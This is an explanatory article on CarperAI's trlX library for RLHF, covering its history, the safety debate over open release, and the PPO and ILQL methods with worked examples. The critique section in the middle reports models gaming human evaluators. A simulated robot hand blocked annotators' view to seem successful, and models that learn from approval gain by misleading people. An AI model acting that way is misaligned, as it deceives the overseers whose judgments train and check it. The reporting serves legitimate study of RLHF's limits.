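# trlX: CarperAI's open library for training language models with human feedback

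## Human feedback training and why CarperAI built trlX

trlX is an open-source software library that trains language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for making a model's answers score well on a measure learned from people's preferences. CarperAI, a lab that grew out of the EleutherAI research collective, released it in October 2022. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had by then published strong results with RLHF on large models, but the public code handled only small or mid-sized ones, and CarperAI wanted to close that gap. Its developers added their last code in January 2024, and other libraries now do the same work.

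### How preferences become a training signal

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This training doesn't distinguish helpful continuations from merely likely ones. Given a question, the model may produce an answer or more questions, because web pages contain both. The usual first correction is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people supply examples of good answers and further training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of those answers. Because SFT works by imitation, somebody has to write every example, and the model gets no information about which of its own answers are bad.

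Judging an answer is easier than writing one. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this asymmetry as what RLHF exploits when it works well. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will pick. Comparisons beat direct scores because people use a scale differently and their raw marks come out noisy, according to Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a December 2022 explainer that two of trlX's developers helped write. To build a reward model, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, the paper that documents the library, start from the SFT model and swap its output layer for one that returns a single number. Training then lowers this loss on each pair:

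$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_{\text{chosen}}$ is the score of the answer that the annotator picked and $r_{\text{rejected}}$ is the score of the other. Suppose the reward model gives them 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and its sigmoid, about 0.73, is the model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the chosen answer. The loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the sigmoid would drop to 0.27, the loss would rise to 1.31, and the correction to the scores would be nearly three times as strong. Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

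The last step is reinforcement learning. Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy", a general term for anything that maps a situation to a choice of action. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Given a prompt, the policy generates an answer, called a rollout, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, most often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

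This loop has a known failure. The reward model is only an approximation of human judgment, and a policy that optimizes against it for long enough can end up with gibberish that happens to score well. Trainers therefore keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference})$$

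For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the policy's token probabilities differ from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalized. During training, the reference model only computes how probable the policy's text would have been before training began.

Training is online when the policy learns from rollouts that it generates during the run. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers that already carry rewards. trlX supports both, and its README, CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, has a one-line example of each. The online example takes a reward function, which counts how often "cats" occurs in the output. The offline example takes two texts with their rewards: "dolphins" gets 1 and "geese" gets 100. (Geese are a running joke at EleutherAI.)

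The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still follows the same sequence, from instruction tuning to reward models to reinforcement learning, though it also covers newer methods that train on preferences directly.

### What outsiders could run in 2022

The big labs had described their RLHF work publicly but had not released the model weights. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI had applied RLHF to a language model of 175 billion parameters, Anthropic had described models from 10 million to 52 billion, and DeepMind had documented work with up to 280 billion. CarperAI complained that these models were "either locked behind APIs or not released". An API lets customers send prompts and get text back without access to the model's weights. CarperAI also cited OpenAI's finding that people preferred the outputs of RLHF models to those of models 100 times larger without it. This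 gave university groups that could never afford the larger models a good reason to want the method.

Some open code for training with human feedback already existed. OpenAI released its own in 2019, when it used human feedback to tune a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, as it reported in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Leandro von Werra rebuilt that work in the PyTorch framework as TRL, which Havrilla and colleagues describe as initially a smaller-scale library for tuning the sentiment of text. RL4LMs, released in the same month as trlX, offered a wide range of tasks and metrics but was aimed at mid-sized models. Public frameworks such as DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM could train very large models, but none supported reinforcement learning, and adding it would have taken significant work.

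The combination was missing, and it was hard to build because online training has to hold the policy, the reference model and a reward model of similar size in memory at once. Size mattered for science as well as for products. *Implementing RLHF*, a Weights & Biases tutorial on trlX, describes scale as a necessary condition for reproducing many of the published results.

CarperAI called trlX "the first public implementation of the technique" able to train models with billions of parameters. OpenAI's 2019 code and TRL do not contradict this, because the claim is about size. CarperAI also called the model it planned to build next the first attempt at an open model trained with RLHF. That claim needs a qualification, since OpenAI had published inference code for its 1.3-billion-parameter summarization models in 2020. By 2023 the trlX developers also claimed training at 70 billion parameters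 with the library, which Havrilla and colleagues call unprecedented for open-source RLHF, and the first known open replications of several well-known RLHF models.

It is unclear how well the first version handled billions of parameters. The notes for version 0.2, preserved by the software index Ecosyste.ms, describe it as a "complete revamp" of the initial release, with a new model design that ran 20 times faster than plain PPO. The October code was probably closer to a proof of concept than to a tool a lab could rely on. The README credits von Werra's library, TRL, as the initial inspiration, while the Hugging Face explainer, which von Werra co-wrote, describes trlX as an expanded fork, meaning a copy that its developers then took in their own direction.

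### CarperAI, EleutherAI and Stability AI

Louis Castricato started CarperAI while he was a PhD student at Brown University. According to EleutherAI's history of the period, he finished a project on preference learning toward the end of 2021 and saw that nobody in open source was attempting anything like InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. He set out to fill that gap in mid-spring 2022. About eight months later, the lab had 13 full-time members and more than 40 volunteers. Having full-time members set it apart from EleutherAI, which organized its research on a public chat server and had trouble holding volunteers to their commitments.

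Sources differ on whom CarperAI belonged to. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper about the collective co-written by Castricato, describes CarperAI as a lab within EleutherAI, as did CarperAI itself. Habib, in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*, called it a subsidiary of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. EleutherAI later counted Castricato's lab among the groups that had left to form their own organizations. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because EleutherAI had no formal membership at the time, so a lab could be part of it while a company supplied money and jobs.

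The paper's author list shows the same overlap. Alexander Havrilla, the lead author, was affiliated with CarperAI and Georgia Tech. Maksym Zhuravinskyi, Duy Van Phung and Jonathan Tow listed both CarperAI and Stability AI, and Stella Biderman, Shivanshu Purohit and Quentin Anthony came from EleutherAI. Castricato had been head of language models at Stability AI and team lead at CarperAI, according to his biography in *trlX*, a one-page workshop abstract (Castricato, 2023).

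The public release of trlX can be dated to the week of 10 October 2022 from two sources. CarperAI said in the announcement of its next project that trlX had come out "last week". TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* places that announcement on Wednesday 19 October, the week in which Stability AI reported raising $101 million. The code repository dates from 3 October, according to Ecosyste.ms.

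### The model that never came

The 19 October announcement was mostly a promise by CarperAI and its partners to train and publish an open language model that follows instructions. EleutherAI and a startup called Multi would do the training, Scale AI and Humanloop would help collect the human feedback, and Hugging Face would host the model.

The model was to be "chinchilla-optimal", a term that comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Chinchilla's designers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their rule of thumb for a given computing budget works out to about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Habib, who ran Humanloop, said the model would have 70 billion parameters and be trained from scratch on Stability AI's supercomputer. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would have needed about 1.4 trillion tokens.

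There is no known record of this model's release. The closest models came out in 2023 and had a different origin. In July, Stability AI and CarperAI released two models of about the promised size, described in Stability AI's *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (2023). Both started from Meta's base models, with 65 and 70 billion parameters, and the developers tuned the first by SFT on synthetic data. A smaller chatbot, StableVicuna, did use RLHF, and Stability AI billed it as the first open-source chatbot to do so.

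Meta's models may explain the change of plan. Once researchers had access to strong base models, there was much less reason to spend months of supercomputer time training another. That is a guess, but it fits what EleutherAI wrote when describing its priorities, that by late 2022 the world no longer depended on the collective to train large models.

### Whether to open RLHF at all

CarperAI presented its release as good for safety. It wrote that ordinary language models spread misinformation and reinforce social biases, and that RLHF "dramatically reduces these risks" while making the models more useful, but it offered no measurements of its own. A year later, trlX's developers were more guarded. Havrilla and colleagues warned that models still hallucinate and show bias after RLHF, and hoped that access to trlX would help researchers work on the problem. This argument for access is better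 because it holds even if RLHF turns out to work badly. Biderman made a more general version of it to a US Senate forum in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, where she warned that growing secrecy in AI research was dangerous.

The LessWrong essay *On the importance of open sourcing reward models*, written outside CarperAI, makes a more detailed case for openness. It argues that developers will be tempted to skip safety if it takes extra money or time or reduces performance, and that free reward models would lessen these drawbacks. They would also let many people look for failures in reward models while the stakes are still low, and let the public see whose values the models encode. On the danger of openness, the essay argues that a model's abilities come mostly from pretraining, so opening the later stage gives others little extra capability.

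That answer is weaker than it looks, because the same essay credits human feedback with making ChatGPT useful to ordinary people and with gains equal to a hundredfold increase in model size. RLHF may only bring out abilities the model already had, but someone who worries about what people will do with a model cares about the abilities those people can use.

Critics in the AI safety community objected more broadly that RLHF research makes AI systems more profitable and so speeds up development before anyone knows how to control them. Its defenders replied that companies would have adopted the method anyway, and that more ambitious safety techniques need the same machinery. Whoever is right about the early research, the objection has limited force against trlX, because the leading labs already had RLHF and the library mainly made it available to others.

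Misuse is the more serious worry. trlX optimizes whatever reward function a user supplies, including one that rewards abuse or propaganda. CarperAI's announcement discusses harmful uses only as a problem with models that lack RLHF. Will McKeon-White, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that open projects of this kind need oversight to keep bad actors from misusing the models. Phang and colleagues concede that not everything should be public. They write that EleutherAI gives serious thought to its major releases and relies on community norms for the rest. Those norms may work on a chat server, but they don't bind strangers who download the code, which carries the permissive MIT license.

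One objection is that RLHF does not do what CarperAI said it does. OpenAI saw a small case of this in 2019, when its labelers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, and the models learned to copy. Casper and colleagues describe many more cases. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand, which annotators watched on a flat screen, learned to move into their line of sight to an object instead of reaching for it. In another, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors. Casper and colleagues consider some of these problems tractable, such as careless mistakes by annotators. They consider others fundamental: people cannot reliably judge very difficult work, and a model that learns from approval can gain by misleading them.

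These findings count against the claim of dramatically lower risk and give outsiders more reason to want working code. Casper and colleagues ask companies to disclose details of their RLHF training so that others can audit it, a narrower request than open release. But disclosure does not let anyone rerun the training with one thing changed. A commenter on the LessWrong essay noted that CarperAI planned to publish RLHF versions of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter EleutherAI model, and urged researchers to compare their internal workings with those of ordinary models. Havrilla and colleagues later released their models from every stage of the pipeline, so outsiders can examine a model before and after each step.

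## Online training with PPO and fitting large models into memory

A trlX user starts online training with one call, `trlx.train(model, reward_fn=...)`. The first argument names a pretrained model, and the second is a function that takes a list of texts and returns a number for each. In a sentiment example from Weights & Biases, the function runs a classifier over GPT-2's output and returns the probability that the text is positive. For full RLHF, the function calls a trained reward model instead. The function can score text by any method. One early example, listed by Ecosyste.ms, trained a model to write programs and used a code interpreter to check them.

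### One PPO cycle

trlX first collects answers and then learns from them. The collecting step, documented in trlX's *Trainers*, takes a chunk of prompts, generates an answer to each, compares the token probabilities with the reference model's, and stores the results. It continues until it has a set number of rollouts, 1,024 by default.

The reward function scores a whole answer, but the policy picks one token at a time, so PPO needs a reward for each token:

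$$r_t = -\beta \left[\log \pi(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\right] + \begin{cases} s & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi(y_t)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to token $y_t$ given the text before it, $s$ is the score, and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The term in brackets is the log-ratio, and its average over tokens sampled from the policy is the KL divergence.

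Suppose an answer has three tokens with log-ratios of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, the KL coefficient is 0.1 and the score is 1.0. The first token is about 22% more likely under the policy than under the reference model, so its reward is −0.02. The second is less likely under the policy, so its reward is 0.01. The third has a penalty of 0.04 but also receives the score, so its reward is 0.96. The three rewards sum to 0.95, which is the score minus the total penalty of 0.05. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's current version of PPO, defines the total reward in the same way.

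Almost all of the reward now sits on the last token, although the earlier ones may have made the answer good. PPO spreads the credit with a value estimate $V_t$, a prediction of the reward still to come, which an extra output on the model learns to make. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better things went than this prediction. trlX computes it by generalized advantage estimation, working backward from the end of the answer:

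$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

After the last token, $V$ and $A$ are zero. The discount $\gamma$ is 1 in trlX's usual settings, so a later reward counts as much as an early one. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the calculation relies on later rewards rather than the value estimates. At 1 it uses all the later rewards, which are accurate but noisy, and at 0 it extends only one token ahead. trlX's developers used 0.95.

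| Token | Log-ratio | Reward | Value estimate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.7 | 0.26 |

The last advantage is 0.96 − 0.7 = 0.26. For the second token, $\delta$ is 0.01 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.11, and adding 0.95 × 0.26 gives 0.36. The same step gives 0.42 for the first token. All three are positive because the answer did better than the value estimates predicted. Training then moves each value estimate toward the sum of its old value and its advantage, so the first would move from 0.5 toward 0.92. By default, trlX also normalizes the advantages across a batch.

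The policy update comes last. Answers are expensive to generate, so PPO uses each batch for several updates, four in the developers' main experiments. After the first of these, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. PPO tracks this with a second ratio, $\rho_t$, the token's probability now divided by its probability when the policy generated it, and maximizes:

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)$$

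Suppose the second token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.26, a ratio of 1.3. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, clipping cuts the ratio to 1.2, and the objective is 1.2 × 0.36 = 0.43 instead of 0.47. Raising the probability further would not increase the objective, so this token no longer contributes to the policy update. If the advantage were −0.36, the minimum would select the unclipped value, −0.47, and the update would still push the probability back down. Clipping removes the incentive to move too far in a direction that looked good but still allows updates that correct a mistake. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to a newer library, describes the same components.

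### Where the memory and the time go

The weights of a 20-billion-parameter model take 40 GB at two bytes per parameter, half the memory of the largest GPUs in the trlX experiments. A policy, a reference model and a reward model of this size need 120 GB for their weights alone.

Generation takes most of the time. Havrilla and colleagues found that it can take up to ten times as long as a combined forward and backward pass, in which the model processes a text and then works out how each weight should change. To write 256 tokens, the model has to run 256 times, one after another, and each run waits for the weights to arrive from memory. In training, the GPU handles all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Generation is slower even though it accounts for only about 20% of the computation in Microsoft's RLHF pipeline, according to *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023).

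A larger batch helps with generation because each reading of the weights is used for more prompts. Training can't always use the same batch size, since the backward pass needs every layer's intermediate results, which fill the memory quickly. trlX therefore has separate settings, `chunk_size` for generation and `batch_size` for training. A class called the orchestrator originally managed this split, as trlX's *Orchestrators* describes. Version 0.5 removed the class from the interface and moved its job into the trainer, though the 2023 paper still mentions it.

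Weights & Biases' *trlx LORA support* uses the settings in a small-scale test on GPT-J. The policy generated 16 answers at a time and trained on them in batches of eight, with four updates per batch, for a total of eight updates per round of generation.

### Training fewer weights

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and a user can freeze the lower ones so that training changes only the top layers. The frozen layers are then identical in the policy and the reference model, so one copy can serve both. trlX runs the text through the shared layers once, then through both the trained and the original top layers. Havrilla and colleagues credit this design, the Hydra architecture, to DeepMind's 2022 work on dialogue agents.

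If a model has 32 layers and only two are trainable, the reference model needs a copy of only those two, or about 6% of the layers. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, this cuts the reference copy from 13.8 GB to about 0.9 GB, excluding the embeddings. It also saves the computation for the other 30 layers.

Havrilla and colleagues tested how freezing layers affects reward on a sentiment task, using models of 125 million to 20 billion parameters. They trained each model for 6,000 steps on eight GPUs and varied the share of frozen layers. At every size, they could freeze about half the layers and still reach the maximum reward. Freezing all but two layers harmed the larger models more, perhaps because those models learn the complex features of a task in their middle layers. The setting in the example above therefore saves the most memory but may not be a good choice for a large model.

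For the larger models, freezing layers saved nearly 50% of the memory without reducing the reward. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With common number formats, each parameter takes 14 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient, eight for the running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps, and two for the reference copy. Freezing half the layers halves everything except the policy's own weights, which reduces the average to eight bytes per parameter, or 43% less.

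The developers call the sentiment task a toy problem, so the one-half figure may not hold elsewhere. On harder tasks, they found that freezing made training more stable because it kept the policy closer to the original model. In some cases they could drop the KL penalty, and with it the reference model. They trained only the top eight layers of their summarization and dialogue models. *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, a December 2022 Weights & Biases report, describes extending the sharing to the reward model, whose bottom layers were also kept frozen.

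Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory differently. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix $W$ holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so together they hold 8,192 weights. Leaving out the added term restores the original model, so software can compute the reference probabilities without a second copy of the model.

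When LoRA covered all the layers, rank 1 was enough to reach the maximum reward on the sentiment task. On a model with 6.9 billion parameters, this setup trained 0.03% of the weights, about two million, and cut memory use threefold. The base weights and intermediate results still take up memory, so memory use fell much less than the number of trained weights. For an earlier trlX release, CarperAI claimed only about 30% less memory and 20% less time. The baseline probably explains the difference, because the GPT-J test from that period trained only eight layers even without LoRA.

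LoRA also shortened offline training with ILQL, the library's other method. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Havrilla and colleagues reached the maximum reward with a 6.9-billion-parameter model in 58 minutes instead of 286, on the same number of GPUs. They used a different learning rate for the LoRA runs, which may explain part of the speedup.

A third option, 8-bit Adam, stores the optimizer's running averages in one byte each instead of four. It cut memory by 15% in one of the project's examples. Havrilla and colleagues report that Hydra, LoRA and the DeepSpeed framework together reduced GPT-J's memory overhead by up to 75% with little effect on reward. They also report that freezing and LoRA made RLHF possible for medium-sized models on a single consumer GPU. CarperAI recommended that users who still ran out of memory start with the lowest settings (one sample per batch, texts of at most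 128 tokens and every transformer layer frozen) and then raise them.

### Splitting a model across GPUs

Past a certain size, a model has to be spread over many GPUs. trlX supported several ways to do this:

- Data parallelism gives each GPU a full copy of the model and different samples, then averages the gradients. It adds speed but saves no memory. DeepSpeed's ZeRO method removes the duplication by giving each GPU a share of the weights, gradients and optimizer data and fetching the rest when needed.
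- Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices. Each GPU computes part of every layer, so the GPUs must exchange results constantly.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs and sends small batches through them in succession. In the naive form that TRL had in 2023, most GPUs sit idle while one works.
- Sequence parallelism divides the positions in a text among GPUs, which reduces the intermediate results that each has to store.

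For models of up to 20 billion parameters, trlX used Hugging Face's Accelerate with DeepSpeed, and Havrilla and colleagues could "comfortably" train models of this size on a single machine with several GPUs. The January 2023 tutorial had put the limit for Accelerate at 30 billion. Above 20 billion, CarperAI pointed users to NVIDIA's NeMo, which combines tensor, pipeline and sequence parallelism. trlX added NeMo support for ILQL in version 0.5 and for PPO in version 0.7.

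Havrilla and colleagues wrote that no other RLHF library offered all three forms of parallelism for large models. DeepSpeed-Chat had tensor parallelism, but Yao and colleagues used it for generation and relied on ZeRO for training.

### Speed against DeepSpeed-Chat

The extra parallelism did not make trlX faster. Havrilla and colleagues compared the two systems on PPO training of OPT, Meta's family of open models, and measured samples per second per GPU:

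| Model | DeepSpeed-Chat | trlX | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 2.1 | 2.0 | Alike |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.44 | 0.41 | Alike |
| OPT 30B | 0.14 | 0.12 | DeepSpeed-Chat with LoRA, trlX training all weights |
| OPT 66B | 0.076 | 0.043 | DeepSpeed-Chat with LoRA, trlX with Hydra and half the parameters trainable |

trlX was 5% slower on the smallest model and 43% slower on the largest. Only the first two rows compare like with like. The DeepSpeed-Chat figures in the other two are conversions from published training times: 131,900 samples in 4 hours on 64 GPUs for the 30-billion model, and in 7.5 hours for the 66-billion one. At 30 billion the comparison is unfair to trlX, which had many more weights to update. The last row is harder to excuse, because there trlX also trained only part of the model. (The main text of the paper has trlX training every parameter in both rows, but the note under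 the table corrects this for the largest model.)

Near parity with DeepSpeed-Chat at the small sizes is still respectable, because Yao and colleagues had reported that DeepSpeed-Chat ran 1.4 to 10.5 times as fast as a plain Hugging Face setup on several GPUs. But their published runs used a reward model of only 350 million parameters, so users can't learn much from either system's figures about training with a large one.

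The developers claim that trlX could train models with 70 billion parameters. Havrilla and colleagues published human judgments and benchmark scores only for models of up to 20 billion, so they offer no evidence that PPO improved the answers of a 70-billion-parameter model. Later frameworks run on far more hardware. *RLAX* (2025), for example, used 1,024 Google TPU chips to train a 32-billion-parameter model.

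### What made PPO fail

PPO was sensitive to its settings, partly because its updates are noisy. Each update relies on a sample of answers whose scores vary, and a small sample can move the policy in the wrong direction. Havrilla and colleagues found a large batch crucial and used at least 128 answers across all GPUs.

The developers also scaled the rewards, dividing them by a running estimate of their standard deviation without subtracting the mean. They write that this "significantly improves" performance but call it a small boost in their appendix, so its value is uncertain. For summarization, the Weights & Biases tutorial instead subtracted the reward model's score for a human-written summary of the same post. A reward of zero then means that the model's summary scored the same as the human-written one, which makes rewards comparable across easy and difficult posts.

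They set the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁶, which they describe as ten times lower than the rate for supervised training. Results on small models were a poor guide to this choice. Weights & Biases' *Hyperparameter Optimization Report* describes an automated search from November 2022, run on the sentiment task with GPT-2, in which a rate 28 times higher gave the best results. The KL coefficient chosen in that search was 0.1, while the later summarization and dialogue runs used 0.005 (or 0.01, according to the appendix).

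Some problems with PPO training came from bugs in trlX itself. Version 0.4 fixed an inaccuracy in the PPO ratio, version 0.6 corrected the KL value that trlX used to adjust the penalty during a run, and version 0.7 fixed a bug in the log-ratio. Bugs like these are hard to notice because they don't crash training, and a user who gets poor results might well blame the learning rate.

Havrilla and colleagues saw "heavy overfit to the reward model" when the KL penalty was too weak or when a run went on too long, even with good settings. They stopped training early to limit this. Larger batches also helped because they meant fewer policy updates over the same prompts.

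It is difficult to know when to stop training. According to trlX's *Configs*, the library by default saved the checkpoint with the highest mean reward as the best one, but an overfitted policy can have the highest reward. Users could supply a second function, `metric_fn`, to track another measure of quality at each evaluation, but they had to find that measure themselves.

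## Offline training with ILQL and the tests of both methods

trlX provides Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) for offline training. ILQL needs no rollouts, so it skips the slowest part of PPO. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method four months before trlX came out.

ILQL is meant to do better than the data it learns from. SFT copies bad answers along with good ones. Developers can discard the bad ones first, but then the model never sees what to avoid. ILQL trains on both good and bad answers and learns how much reward each possible next token is likely to lead to.

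### Learning token values from a fixed dataset

ILQL estimates two quantities. $Q(h,a)$ is the expected reward if the text so far is $h$ and the next token is $a$. $V(h)$ is the expected reward from $h$ before the next token is chosen. trlX computes both with small extra networks, called heads, on top of the language model. The V-head returns one number, and the Q-head returns one for every token in the vocabulary.

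The Q-head learns from a temporal-difference loss, which compares estimates at successive tokens:

$$\left(r + \gamma V(h') - Q(h,a)\right)^2$$

Here $h'$ is the text after adding token $a$, $r$ is the token's reward and $\gamma$ is the discount, as in PPO. The answer's last token receives the whole reward, so its Q is trained on the reward itself, while each earlier Q is trained on the value of the text that follows.

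trlX first standardizes the rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In the README's example, "dolphins" and "geese" go in with rewards of 1 and 100 and come out with −0.71 and 0.71. Rewards of 1 and 2 would have given the same result.

The V-head is harder to train. Ideally, $V$ would equal the Q of the best next token. But the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, the data show only a few of them at any given point, and the highest Q among the rest is quite possibly a mistake. An online method would try that token and find out. ILQL can't, so it uses an expectile loss, which considers only the tokens in the data and leans toward the better ones:

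$$L_V = \begin{cases} \tau\,(Q-V)^2 & \text{if } Q \ge V \\ (1-\tau)\,(Q-V)^2 & \text{if } Q < V \end{cases}$$

Suppose the data contain two continuations of the same text, equally often, with Q-values of 1 and −1. With $\tau$ at 0.5, $V$ settles at their average, 0. With $\tau$ at 0.7, the setting in a Weights & Biases test, $V$ settles at 0.4, and at 0.9 it settles at 0.8. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the higher Q-value.

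This matters for the earlier tokens, because $V$ is their target. In an example from Snell and colleagues, good film reviews tend to begin with "The movie was" and bad ones with "The movie wasn't", but the very best also begin with "The movie wasn't". A method that averages over the data learns to avoid "wasn't", while ILQL can learn to write it and continue as the best reviews do. Snell and colleagues built the same pattern into a dataset of games of Wordle, the word-guessing puzzle, and only ILQL ranked the two openings correctly.

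Preference data probably offer fewer opportunities for this, because they usually contain two answers to each prompt and the answers soon diverge. Few partial texts in the data therefore have more than one continuation.

To keep the estimates stable, trlX trains the V-head on the outputs of a slowly updated copy of the Q-head, so that errors in the two heads don't reinforce each other. It also trains two Q-heads by default and uses the lower of their estimates, which counters overestimation.

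### Choosing the next token

During generation, trlX multiplies the advantage, $Q - V$, by a setting $\beta$ and adds it to the log-probability of each token. The result is:

$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{LM}}(a \mid h)\; e^{\beta\,(Q(h,a) - V(h))}$$

Suppose that there are three candidate tokens and $V$ is 0.3:

| Token | Language model's probability | Q | Q − V | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 4 |
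|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

For token B at $\beta = 4$, the product is 0.30 × $e^{0.4}$, or 0.45. Dividing this by the sum of the three products, 0.94, gives a probability of 0.48. Token C has the highest Q but still ends up less likely than B because the language model gives it a low probability. $V$ is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out here and matters only in training. Users can change $\beta$ without retraining, and setting it to zero restores the language model's own probabilities.

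A wrong Q on an unlikely token can spoil the result. Suppose a fourth token has a probability of 1%, never occurs at this point in the data, and gets a Q of 1.5 by mistake. Its advantage is 1.2, which would multiply its weight by $e^{4.8}$, or about 122, and give it more than half of the total probability. By default, trlX keeps only the 20 highest-scoring tokens, but it applies this filter after adding the advantages, so the filter would not remove the bad token.

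A conservative loss reduces this risk during training. It treats the Qs as if they were a language model's scores for the next token:

$$-\log \frac{e^{Q(h,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(h,a')}}$$

Lowering this loss raises the Q-value of the token in the data relative to the Q-values of all other tokens. Snell and colleagues found that any small weight below 1 typically works for this term, and Weights & Biases used 0.1.

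trlX adds a fourth loss, which trains the language model itself on the answers in the data and can give more weight to tokens with a high advantage. Supervised training thus happens in the same run. This may be why Havrilla and colleagues saw little benefit from starting ILQL with an SFT model.

### The price of the extra heads

Snell and colleagues reported that ILQL took twice as long to train as supervised methods. Their version needed three transformers during training and two during generation. trlX attaches the heads to the language model, so it uses one transformer for both training and generation.

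The heads are still large. Each Q-head in trlX's early code has two layers, the first of which doubles the width. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each Q-head has about 440 million weights. Two Q-heads and their slow copies add nearly 1.8 billion, about a quarter the size of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. CarperAI advised users who ran out of memory to turn off the second Q-head.

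The Q-heads also made finished models harder to share. PPO produces an ordinary language model that any standard software can run. An ILQL model works as intended only if the software uses the Q-heads at every token, and Hugging Face's generation code didn't do this. In an early README, CarperAI warned that users could export only PPO models in Hugging Face's format. In *CarperAI/trlx*, von Werra, Tow and colleagues (2023) announced that version 0.5 added a special model class for saving, loading and uploading ILQL models, but users still needed trlX, or equivalent code, to generate text with a downloaded model.

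### Labels and training time

For their own experiments, Havrilla and colleagues gave a reward of +1 to each answer that annotators had chosen and −1 to each answer they had rejected. They also tried using scores from a reward model as labels, and were surprised to find that the simple +1 and −1 labels worked better.

They believe this is because a reward model sometimes scores the rejected answer higher. Their best reward model for dialogue ordered only 72% of the test pairs correctly. The ±1 labels always follow the annotator's choice and don't require training a reward model. Another reason may be that a reward model can score every answer to one prompt higher than every answer to another, even when the answers are no better, and ILQL has to learn these shifts too.

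Human labels also have a weakness, because two nearly equal answers get +1 and −1 just as an excellent and a terrible one do. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a later offline method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In controlled experiments, an explicit preference model was a key reason repeated rounds of training beat a single offline run. Zhang then used such a model's probabilities as training targets and proved a tighter error bound than for DPO with hard labels. A probability of 0.55 marks a pair as nearly tied, which ±1 labels cannot do. The trlX result is therefore evidence against using raw scores from a mediocre reward model with ILQL, but not against using reward models in offline training generally.

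LoRA saved even more time with ILQL at 20 billion parameters than at 6.9 billion. Havrilla and colleagues measured how long each model took to reach its highest reward on Anthropic's dialogue data:

| Model | Highest reward | Minutes | GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | −1.88 | 156 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B with LoRA | −1.89 | 28 | 16 | 7.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −1.77 | 286 | 16 | 76 |
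| Pythia 6.9B with LoRA | −1.68 | 58 | 16 | 15 |

At 20 billion parameters, LoRA cut the GPU time by a factor of 11 with almost no loss of reward. LoRA covered only the last eight layers of that model, and the LoRA runs' different learning rate may again have contributed to these results. Havrilla and colleagues write that ILQL takes a fraction of the compute that PPO does, but they give no PPO times for the same task, so the fraction is unknown.

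### Summarizing Reddit posts

The developers tested trlX by repeating two well-known experiments, starting with OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries. The dataset from that work has about 130,000 Reddit posts, each with a summary by its author, and about 93,000 training comparisons in which hired labelers picked the better of two summaries.

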